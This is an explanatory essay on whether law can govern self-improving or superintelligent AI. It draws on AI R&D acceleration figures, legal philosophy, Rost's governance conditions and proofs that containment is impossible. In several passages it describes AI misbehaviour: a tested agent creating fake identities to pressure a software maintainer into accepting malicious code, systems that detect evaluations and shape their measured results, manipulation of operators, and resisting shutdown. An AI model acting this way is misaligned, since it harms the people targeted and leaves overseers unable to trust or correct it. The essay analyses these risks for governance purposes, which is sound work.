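# Can a Self-Improving AI System Be Governed by Law?

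## What would it mean for law to govern a self-improving system?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed example of one. A self-improving system is an AI system that does a substantial part of the work of making itself or its successor more capable. It can do this with human help and without excelling at everything. Such a system could lead to superintelligence through what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of a model speeds up work on the next. If this went on for long enough, the models might become far more capable than the people who started it.

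People disagree about whether law can do anything about that prospect. Some hold that a sufficiently powerful system would be beyond any law, and that anyone who drafts statutes for it misunderstands what kind of thing it is. Others answer that law does not have to address the system, because it binds the people and companies that build, own and run it, however clever the system gets. Both sides are talking about legal governance, meaning rules that a public authority makes, addresses to someone, and backs with means of enforcement. A company's own safety policy does not count, however strict, because the company can rewrite it.

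### How far self-improvement has gone by late 2026

Most of the figures come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic had put the share below 1 percent in February. The number deserves some caution because "leads" is the company's own word, people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. The company's next target is a full AI researcher by March 2028, according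 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

A share of the work is a poor measure of speed, though, and speed determines how much time a legislature or a court would have. The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

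Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. After October 2025, that score climbed at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic was using more computing power than before, but the growth in training compute had not sped up. A hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR, partly by elimination, credited about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and said the true speed-up might lie between 1.3 and 3 times.

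The 80 percent figure rests heavily on METR's judgement, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to specify and score, which are just part of what researchers do. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet measured progress only doubled. The staff may overrate the model, or it may speed up work that isn't what limits progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research, and he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly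 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal safety rulebook, sets a threshold at the point where AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.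 Cotra works at METR but had no part in its review.

Four days later, in an amendment dated 10 November to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that filing with a safety document for Anthropic's newest released model, dated one day earlier, in which the company wrote that the model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

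Whether a self-improving system exists yet depends on how much human involvement the term allows. Some writers reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its own successor with no human help, and no known system does that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that models cannot yet do it but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under the looser definition, which requires only that the system do a substantial part of the work, Anthropic's current systems very likely qualify already.

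### What a legal rule consists of

A working legal rule has an addressee, a standard of conduct, a way to prove breach, and a sanction. A speed limit, for example, is addressed to drivers. The standard is the number on the sign, a camera supplies the proof, and the sanction is a fine. If cars had no number plates, the limit would still be law, but most drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

Lawmakers can put such rules into effect in several ways. Under civil liability, a person who is harmed can sue, and a court can order whoever is responsible to pay damages. Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes, and a court can fine or imprison the offender. Companies can also be prosecuted, but not imprisoned. Licensing requires a public authority's approval before an activity begins, and the authority can later withdraw it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, with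 penalties for disobeying it.

These tools differ in timing. Damages and punishment come after the harm and can prevent it only through deterrence. A licensing authority can refuse permission before anything has gone wrong, and a court can sometimes grant an injunction to prevent an imminent harm. This difference matters a good deal for a technology whose worst outcomes might leave nobody able to sue.

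None of this requires unusual drafting. Amodei announced in the same November post that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models, and he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times reported. If a legislature enacted the longer wait, the rule would apply to every frontier developer and impose no duties on the model itself. The standard would be a number of days, and the penalty could be a fine or the loss of a licence. Proving a violation would be the hard part, because it would take place on the company's own computers and someone from outside would need to see the records.

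### Control of the system and governance of its keepers

Control is the practical ability to make a system act, refrain or stop. Governance, in the legal sense, concerns the conduct of people around the system. People easily confuse the two because "we cannot govern it" can describe a failure of either.

Law can govern something that is unable to obey it by placing duties on the people responsible. In Britain, anyone who wants to keep a tiger at home needs a licence from the local council under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. The council can attach conditions about the enclosure, and a keeper who breaks them commits an offence. Law governs dams in the same way, by requiring the operator of a large reservoir to bring in a qualified engineer to inspect it.

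Law can therefore govern a self-improving system without the system obeying it, but most of what law can usefully demand of the operator depends on the operator being able to control the system. A council can sensibly require a tiger's keeper to have a strong cage because strong cages hold tigers. If no safeguard could contain a self-improving system, requiring safeguards would be worthless, and prosecuting the operator afterwards would do little for the people harmed. Whether control had been lost or had never existed, the law could still regulate the decision to build or acquire such a system, including by banning it.

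In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed, but depends on choices by the people who build the technology and the societies that govern it. He is not neutral, since his company's business depends on the view that AI can be built carefully. But one can accept that human choices change the risk without sharing his optimism about how far they can reduce it.

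The main weakness of the tiger comparison is that an AI system can help its keepers design a stronger system and fill in the inspection records, which a tiger cannot. Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude takes on more of the company's work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could make those processes hard for any human to understand and control (quoted in Zinner). A law that works through keepers depends on them knowing what the system is doing.

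### What a category error is

The claim that law could not apply to a superintelligence, even in principle, borrows an idea from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagined a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. His hosts have to explain that the university is the way all of these are organised, not another building alongside them.

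Ryle called this a category mistake. The visitor has put the university in the same class as the colleges, when it belongs to a different type. He has no false beliefs about the colleges themselves, so seeing more of them would not help. (Ryle's real target was the idea of the mind as a ghostly extra object behind a person's behaviour.) More generally, a category mistake is treating a thing as the wrong type of thing, so that what one says of it cannot apply. "Tuesday weighs four kilos" is a mistake of this sort, because days do not have weights.

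Applied to AI, the accusation is that law suits only beings that can understand a command and have something to lose by ignoring it, so legislating for a superintelligence would be as confused as legislating for an earthquake or a god. Whether the accusation holds depends on whom the legislation addresses, and Ryle's story could also be used against the accuser. Someone who has seen the duties on the developer, the owner and the operator, and then asks where the law governing the AI is, seems to be making the same mistake as Ryle's visitor.

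### Four claims inside "it cannot be governed"

People who call a superintelligence ungovernable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The conceptual claim is that law cannot address such a system. No experiment bears on it. Doubling or halving METR's figures, for example, would not change whether a rule about AI has a proper addressee.

Someone else may mean the technical claim that the system cannot be contained, that is, kept from affecting anything outside a set boundary. Some computer scientists have offered mathematical proofs that no general method can guarantee containment of a superintelligence. The hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026 are also relevant to this claim, though escaping one enclosure does not show that every enclosure would fail. As with the tiger, a person can accept the technical claim and conclude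 that the law should forbid building the system.

The institutional claim is that states are too slow, too weak or too poorly informed to govern a self-improving system. A fair amount of evidence supports this as a description of 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Outside evaluators get access only at the companies' discretion, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts with the far stricter independence of bank examiners. Even the companies may notice developments late. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added a week later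 that it had already failed to notice one in time. A regulator who depends on Anthropic's data would learn later still. But bank examiners exist because legislatures created them, and a legislature could give AI examiners the same powers, so even if the institutional claim is true now, it may be false in three years.

The last claim is that if one developer declines to build AI, a competitor will. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. In November he added that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces this passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026),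 in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, starts from the same short lead but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead could cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research now to show that it is serious about an agreement.

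Both men assume that American companies would obey an American rule. A ban can put a rival ahead only if the companies it covers comply. Anyone who makes the competition argument therefore already accepts that law can govern the building of these systems within one country, and is disputing whether it can govern it internationally.

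## Is governing a godlike technology a category error?

If law could not address a superintelligence even in principle, it would hardly matter how fast legislatures work or whether China would sign a treaty. Few of the people who take this view spell out the reasoning. A fair reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Law can govern only those whom a public authority is able to understand, catch and punish.
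2. No human authority could understand, catch or punish a superintelligence.
3. So law cannot govern a superintelligence.

To prohibit conduct, a legislature has to understand it well enough to describe it, and a superintelligence might have options that nobody had thought of when the rule was drafted. Investigators have to notice a breach and trace it to whoever committed it, which is hard if the culprit is better at hiding evidence than they are at finding it. Punishment requires something that the offender values and the state can take away. Prison is no punishment for software, and the threat of switching it off works only if the software cannot prevent it.

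The best legal support for this view comes from *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a draft book chapter by a law professor at the National University of Singapore. Chesterman writes that licensing, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability". They depend on the state being able to compel obedience, but a superintelligence might predict and defeat every attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into doing what it wanted. He thinks an emergency off switch is reassuring only while machines remain fallible.

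So far the objection concerns only a lack of power, which is not a category error. A burglar whom the police never catch has still broken the law, and his escape does not show that the law against burglary was misconceived. To show that an unenforceable rule would not be law, the objection needs a theory of what law is.

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin defined laws as commands, and a command as a wish backed by the power and the will to harm whoever disobeys. By that definition, a statute addressed to a being that the state could never harm would be a wish rather than a law.

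Most legal philosophers have since given up Austin's definition, largely because of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart objected that it makes law look like a gunman's orders, and that many laws, such as those on how to make a valid will, contain no threat. But Hart also thought that a legal system exists only where people generally obey its rules. It can survive some uncatchable burglars, but not a whole population of them. Part of the conceptual claim therefore still holds. If superintelligences did most of what mattered in a society and nobody could make them obey, it would be odd to say that human law governed that society. If one AI system ignored a single statute, that would be an ordinary failure of enforcement.

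### Where "godlike" comes from

The word "godlike" makes the objection seem stronger than it is, because it suggests something beyond the reach of law. The American biologist E. O. Wilson popularized the phrase at a public debate at Harvard in 2009, when he said that humanity's real problem was having Palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and god-like technology. He was talking about technology in general, and the godlike power belonged to the humans who used it. He criticized the institutions for being out of date, which is a reason to build better ones.

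Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, applied the adjective to the machine rather than its users. In a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023, he used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it. Hogarth did the most to attach the phrase to AI, and he thought governments should deal with the technology. He wanted to slow the race to build it. Two months after the essay, the British government appointed him to chair its new AI taskforce, which grew into the UK's AI Security Institute.

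AI companies were using similar language. O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) notes that OpenAI was advertising that its future systems could have "power beyond any technology yet created", and that employees at Anthropic were calling themselves modern-day Robert Oppenheimers. Oppenheimer worked for the US Army, so the comparison does little to support the view that a powerful enough technology escapes the state's control.

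### Three people who doubt that regulation can work

In January 2026, the House of Lords briefly discussed whether the British government was doing enough to regulate superintelligent AI. The discussion reminded one columnist of the Roman emperor Caligula, who declared war on Neptune and had his legions gather seashells as spoils. According to The Spectator Australia's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), superintelligence is coming and no government can stop it, not even Britain, China and the United States acting together.

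The columnist calls punishing the owner of a misbehaving system the obvious answer, but says it would seem unfair if society had asked the owner to give the system free will or if the system had acquired it unaided. The columnist also argues that cutting off the system's electricity or data would start a fight that humans would probably lose. The columnist ends by proposing that AI systems regulate one another through a voluntary association modelled on Ipso, the British press regulator. This proposal is less resigned than the Caligula comparison suggests, although it leaves humans with little to do except encourage the systems to behave.

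Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, is gloomy for a different reason. He thinks lawmakers do not understand technology. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, he recalls the senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could make money if it was free. Before the 2008 crash, he writes, hardly any MPs understood the financial derivatives that caused it, and neither did regulators or the banks' own boards. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that most lawmakers had no real idea what the intelligence agencies were collecting. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies about their risks, and it named one.

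The last item is weak as a survey, but the history is fair. It is a history of regulators, though, and has little to do with what is special about superintelligence. MPs' ignorance would be as much of a problem with any other complicated product, and legislatures can hire people who know more than they do. Rusbridger's examples support the claim that institutions are too weak at present, but they don't show whether law could apply to a superintelligence in principle.

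In *How Power Works*, the former British diplomat Carne Ross says he thinks neither governments nor companies can regulate AI. His practical reasons are that the software exists in millions of copies, that anyone can download and alter the open models, and that countries or companies that expect the winner to take everything have no reason to hold back. His more ambitious reason is that AI is a complex system, in which huge numbers of agents constantly react to one another, and that no authority can impose stability on such a system from above. He thinks this may point to a less centralised approach.

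Ross's complexity argument would rule out far too much. Economies and cities are complex systems in his sense, and nobody controls them, but laws against fraud and drunk driving still change how people in them behave. A law can be worth having even if it doesn't control the whole system. His practical reasons are stronger, and they depend on facts about chips, copies and incentives that could change.

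### The same fear as an argument for a ban

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, has a darker view of the technology than the Spectator columnist and wants much more law. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives outside human control, whereas a nuclear weapon is still a tool that people control. Engineers grow AI systems from enormous amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and do not know how the resulting systems work inside. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what goes on in a model. Because he sees no technical solution on the way, he concludes that governments should ban anyone from building a superintelligence.

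Miotti thinks they could enforce this because the industry is large, visible and dependent on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and the leading designs come overwhelmingly from Nvidia in the United States. The biggest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti expects this advantage to shrink as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient. He warns that within a few years, building a superintelligence might take too little equipment for anyone to monitor.

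By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. He wanted countries to ban superintelligence at home, as a bill introduced in the British Parliament that month would do. He also wanted them to form a coalition that would use its control over chips to stop anyone else from building it. He did not want a global regulator, and he wanted other AI development to continue.

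The narrow supply chain is good evidence that states could find a very large training run, but weaker evidence that they could tell a forbidden run from a permitted one, because both use the same chips and satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing. Inspectors would need access to the data centres and a definition of a forbidden run. Chesterman doubts that legislators can easily define the point at which a machine becomes too much like a human mind, and thinks a ban might push some of the work underground or offshore. He also notes that states have managed to set limits on human cloning and biological and chemical weapons.

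Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, made a similar case in February in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He backs a halt to the research until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He thinks even the great military powers have a reason to sign up, because they are embedding AI in their weapons systems and could lose control of them.

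### Alexandr Wang's doubt

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced on X that superintelligence was arriving. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Wang argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that proof, so models would soon automate it and improve themselves in clearly superhuman ways. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the proof has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. The step from mathematics to research is Wang's own, and it is a big one, because a proof either works or fails, while a research programme can go wrong for months before anyone finds out.

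Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. The word "unconstrained" matters because people could impose constraints. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his remarks on control in full. He also called it lazy thinking for the industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe.

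But he did not ask lawmakers to impose them. He thought a good outcome would probably require "the whole industry" to leave its default path. In a second post, included in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model and mentioned Zuckerberg's call for all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement. The Free Press Journal noted that Wang had not said whether Meta itself was on the default path.

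Members of Congress read the same post and reached a different conclusion. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### The premise that does the work

The Spectator columnist, Miotti and Wang all doubt that humans could control a superintelligence. One proposes that the machines police themselves, another wants an international ban, and the third wants the industry to behave differently. Their shared doubt therefore cannot be the reason to prefer one of these policies over the others.

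The choice between these positions depends mostly on beliefs about people. Resignation makes sense if nobody can stop companies and states from building a superintelligence. Prohibition makes sense if somebody can, and if the danger outweighs what the world would give up. Wang's position also requires believing that competing companies can restrain themselves without being forced to. A person could change their mind about any of these beliefs without learning anything new about the nature of superintelligence.

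Ross thinks chip production is all but impossible to regulate, even with one dominant supplier, while Miotti thinks the dominance of a few suppliers is what makes regulation possible. Miotti has the stronger case on this narrow point, since the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the Netherlands restricts exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. The controls don't stop every shipment, but they show that regulation is far from impossible.

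Another response is to deny that a superintelligence would be beyond control. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so ranking machines against humans is a mistake. It adds that self-improvement could not run away, because virtually all real processes settle into a steady state. It favours regulating AI like cars and aircraft, with clear government standards and independent experts who test and approve the more powerful systems.

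Neither point is very reassuring. A person can be unsure how to rank intelligence in general and still worry about a system that is better at computer security than the people guarding it. Self-improvement would probably level off somewhere, but the argument doesn't show that this would happen before people lost control. The reply is still a useful contrast, because its author wants a fair amount of law while rejecting nearly everything Miotti believes about the technology.

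### Rost's test of cognitive comparability

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, has made the most careful attempt to say what law and government would lose if one party were vastly more intelligent than the other. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that political theory has always assumed that governors and governed have roughly similar minds, an assumption he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens can judge a government's reasons, for instance, because they could follow them with enough effort.

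Rost sets six conditions that an institution with power over people should meet, and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them. He first tests each condition on an existing institution whose expertise or power makes it hard to oversee. Then he applies all six to an imaginary superintelligence with a limited role in government, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Humans could override it, its mandate would need regular renewal, and he generously assumes that it would be trying to do its job.

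| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A risk-scoring tool in criminal sentencing | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Accountability | It discloses what it does, explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Fails for now, though technical progress might help |
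| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest its decisions, so it has no unchecked power over them | The European Commission | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' power to object to EU proposals | Fails, though better design might help |
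| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything around it | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better design might help |

The sentencing case shows what Rost means by a failure of legitimacy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. The developer claimed its method was a trade secret, so nobody outside the company could see how the program worked. Rost calls this opacity, and publishing the method could fix it. He contrasts it with incomprehensibility, where humans could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. He argues that a superintelligence would probably be incomprehensible, because its advantage over humans would come from reasoning in ways they cannot.

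His most useful finding comes from central banks. A bank publishes its minutes, its governor testifies to the legislature, and politicians can appoint a different governor. If the minutes are uninformative, the other two checks still work. With a superintelligence, all three checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge for themselves how well the system is performing. Adding more checks of the same sort would therefore give less protection than it appeared to.

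Rost's paper is a preprint by a single author, and he acknowledges that specialists would want more depth on each institution. He also answers the charge that a test based on democratic theory was bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. He points out that the test gives mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not.

This answer does not address a more serious circularity. Rost defines the gap in ability as "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to keep the safeguards working, so it is true by definition that the safeguards fail under a radical gap. His analysis still shows which safeguards would fail together and why, but it cannot establish whether any real system will create a gap that wide.

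It also concerns an AI that governs people, whereas the category-error objection concerns an AI that is supposed to obey the law. Part of the result still applies, because an inspector who cannot evaluate a system will struggle to tell whether the developer's safety report on it is true. But the developer's directors have ordinary human minds, so they and a judge are still cognitively comparable.

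### Regulators often know less than the people they regulate

Lawmakers don't need to fully understand what they regulate. Most legislators could not run a central bank, but with the help of a few economists they can tell whether inflation is near its target. Drug regulators have approved medicines whose workings nobody could fully explain, because trials showed that patients did better on them. In both cases the law relies on a result that outsiders can check, and leaves the rest to the experts.

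This can go badly when all the expertise sits inside the regulated firms, as it did with derivatives before 2008. Outsiders may not know which results to look at until the damage has happened. Rost notes that the reforms after the crash kept far more of the old system than they changed, so learning from the failure did not guarantee that the problem would be fixed.

Unlike a medicine, an advanced AI system could detect that it is being tested. As Rost points out, a system that was much better than its overseers at modelling the world could anticipate how they would measure its performance and shape the measurements. The regulator might then see excellent results that mainly reflected the system's skill at shaping them.

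Contrary to the objection, then, law can govern some things the authorities don't understand. But the authorities do need some evidence that the regulated party cannot fake. They can usually get it from a bank or a drug company. Whether they could get it from a superintelligence depends partly on how much of the evidence has to pass through the system itself. A superintelligence would find it harder to tamper with electricity meters and chip inventories than with its own answers in a safety test.

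### The trouble with "rogue" AI

Other critics think the objection is convenient for the companies. Ahmed (2026) complains in *‘Going rogue’* that people now describe faulty models as though they were criminals or patients, saying that they "escape", or that they "hallucinate" when they get a simple question wrong. Ahmed argues that if the public believes AI agents act autonomously, the humans who built them seem less responsible.

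He quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, who calls the result "accountability laundering". The designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each suggest that someone else was responsible. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) uses a similar term, "responsibility laundering", for what would happen if AI systems became legal persons, since a company could then blame the bot. An opinion writer at Common Dreams notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were disclosing such incidents while courting investors at valuations approaching a trillion dollars, and says that a rogue agent "doubles as a press release".

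Some of this criticism goes too far. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC that the agents in Anthropic's case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", but that does not fit everything that happened in 2026. Ahmed's own article describes tests in which the AI Security Institute found an agent trying to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. The institute said this kind of behaviour had appeared without specific prompting.

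But people can be responsible for what an agent does even if nobody told it to do it. Somebody decided to run those agents where they could reach real people, somebody else decided how to train them, and both can be held to account.

People who use alarming language about AI do not always excuse the companies that build it. Miotti writes about "a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents" but wants to make it illegal for OpenAI or anyone else to build a superintelligence. The accusation about motives is also weaker than it sounds, because a company can profit from saying something true.

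There is better evidence that talk of superhuman machines can postpone regulation. O'Shaughnessy pointed out that the voluntary commitments negotiated by the White House in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any that then existed. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing scheme to Congress that year, he said it was not aimed at what models could already do, and he dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that the technology would keep improving without new breakthroughs, which looks less reasonable after three years of rapid progress. But his point about postponement still holds, because a company can sincerely welcome rules for godlike AI while selling less powerful systems that those rules do not cover.

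Crawford's shell game, in any case, is a problem of choosing between human defendants. That is a long way from having none.

### The law can address the builder

Even if law could not govern a superintelligence, it could still govern the people who might build one, just as it governs people who keep tigers. The Spectator columnist put regulating AI in the same category as believing that Parliament can reverse climate change. But Parliament has legislated on climate change by regulating what people do. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires a government minister to cut Britain's net emissions.

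Builders meet all the objection's conditions. Judges can understand them, investigators can find their data centres, and they have money, licences and liberty to lose. The columnist's worry about fairness is not much of an obstacle. Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who chooses to keep a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful, and the court does not consider whether the tiger had free will.

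The strength of this reply depends on when the law acts. It is close to decisive if the law acts before anyone has built a superintelligence, because there is not yet a superhuman party to outwit the regulators. There are only companies that want to build one and states that could forbid it. Rival states may refuse to cooperate, and legislators may be slow, but those are familiar difficulties of making and enforcing law.

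The reply is still strong during development, because people can stop a training run, limit what a model can access or decide not to release it. But it starts to depend on what the builders know about their system. Chesterman's worry about manipulation also begins to matter, since a system that could persuade its operators to break the rules could evade any law that relied on them to follow it.

Once humans could no longer affect what the system did, a court order to its builders would not change what happened next. Fear of punishment might have made the builders more careful earlier, but the threat of a trial after a catastrophe deters only people who expect courts to survive it.

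## Do the proofs that a superintelligence cannot be contained show that law is useless?

Ordering a company to contain its AI system is useful only if the company can do it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues offered a mathematical proof that total containment is impossible. The theorem is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. Other writers have made broader arguments against control, but these are not theorems and need to be assessed separately.

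### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will halt, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number will not. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing considered whether a general method could tell the two kinds apart, for every possible program and input. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

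Turing proved that no such method exists. A simplified version of his proof starts by assuming that a perfect halting-checker exists. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If the checker's answer is "halts", the contrary program loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", it stops at once. When the programmer gives the contrary program its own text, the checker's answer about it will be wrong either way, so the checker cannot be perfect.

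Turing proved only that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Particular programs can still be predictable. For example, anyone can see that the counting program halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on the world according to what it computes. They call it containable if some control strategy would stop it from acting whenever it was going to harm people, and let it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker that always finishes and always gives the right answer. The proof that nobody can build one goes as follows:

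1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists.
2. Pick any program and any input for it. As long as this program runs in isolation, it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a second program that runs the first one and, if the first one ever finishes, does something that harms people.
4. The second program is harmful if the first one halts, and harmless if it does not.
5. Running the harm-checker on the second program therefore reveals whether the first one halts.
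6. The first program could have been any program at all, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

This argument does not depend on intelligence, or even on harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the same result for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Being superintelligent is such a property, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from this that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

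Computer viruses are a more familiar case. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without making a mistake. Britain's Computer Misuse Act still made it a crime in 1990 to spread viruses, and imperfect antivirus software has been catching them ever since.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses "containable" in an unusual sense. In the ordinary sense, a sealed room with no cables might contain a system without anyone having to predict what the system would do. Alfonseca and colleagues consider complete isolation, for instance inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They object that it would give up the benefits of having a superintelligence, while even a narrow channel of communication would carry some risk. The theorem is therefore about deciding when it is safe to let a system act, given that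 people want to use it.

The proof also needs three assumptions to extend its result from programs in general to one particular program: a superintelligence could run any program, the state of the world could present it with any input, and it could take at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, the halting problem applies even to a single fixed system, because the system's behaviour might depend on whether some arbitrary program it was running ever finished.

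The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) disputed this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to be easy to check. CSER argued that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and doubted that it would need to run them. A person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people don't choose their calculations at random.

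Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, works only on restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. According to the paper, restrictions of this kind would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. That may be true in practice, but it is a judgement about engineering, and the theorem does not support it.

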